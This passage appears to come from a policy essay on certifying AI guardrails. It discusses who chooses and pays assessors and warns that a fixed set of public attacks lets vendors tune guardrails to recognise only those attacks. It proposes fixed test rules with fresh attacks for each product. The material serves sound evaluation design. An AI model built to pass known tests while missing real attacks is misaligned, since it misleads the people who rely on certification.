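A certification scheme could instead choose, pay and check its assessors the way that worked in Gujarat. Vendors would probably object to the extra cost and to giving their code to an assessor they had not chosen. In the EU, providers already have no choice of assessor for some high-stakes systems. When police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public authority acts as the notified body.

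Any successful standard also gives vendors a target to tune their products to. Corporate Compliance Insights describes how evaluation frameworks tend to become checklists, until completing the process matters almost as much as what it was meant to find out. A scheme with a fixed set of public attacks would soon certify guardrails that recognised those attacks. The scheme could instead fix test rules such as the attackers' access, budget and definition of success, and have the assessor prepare new attacks for every product. Scores from different years would be harder to compare, so the assessor could also rerun a few old attacks and report those results separately.
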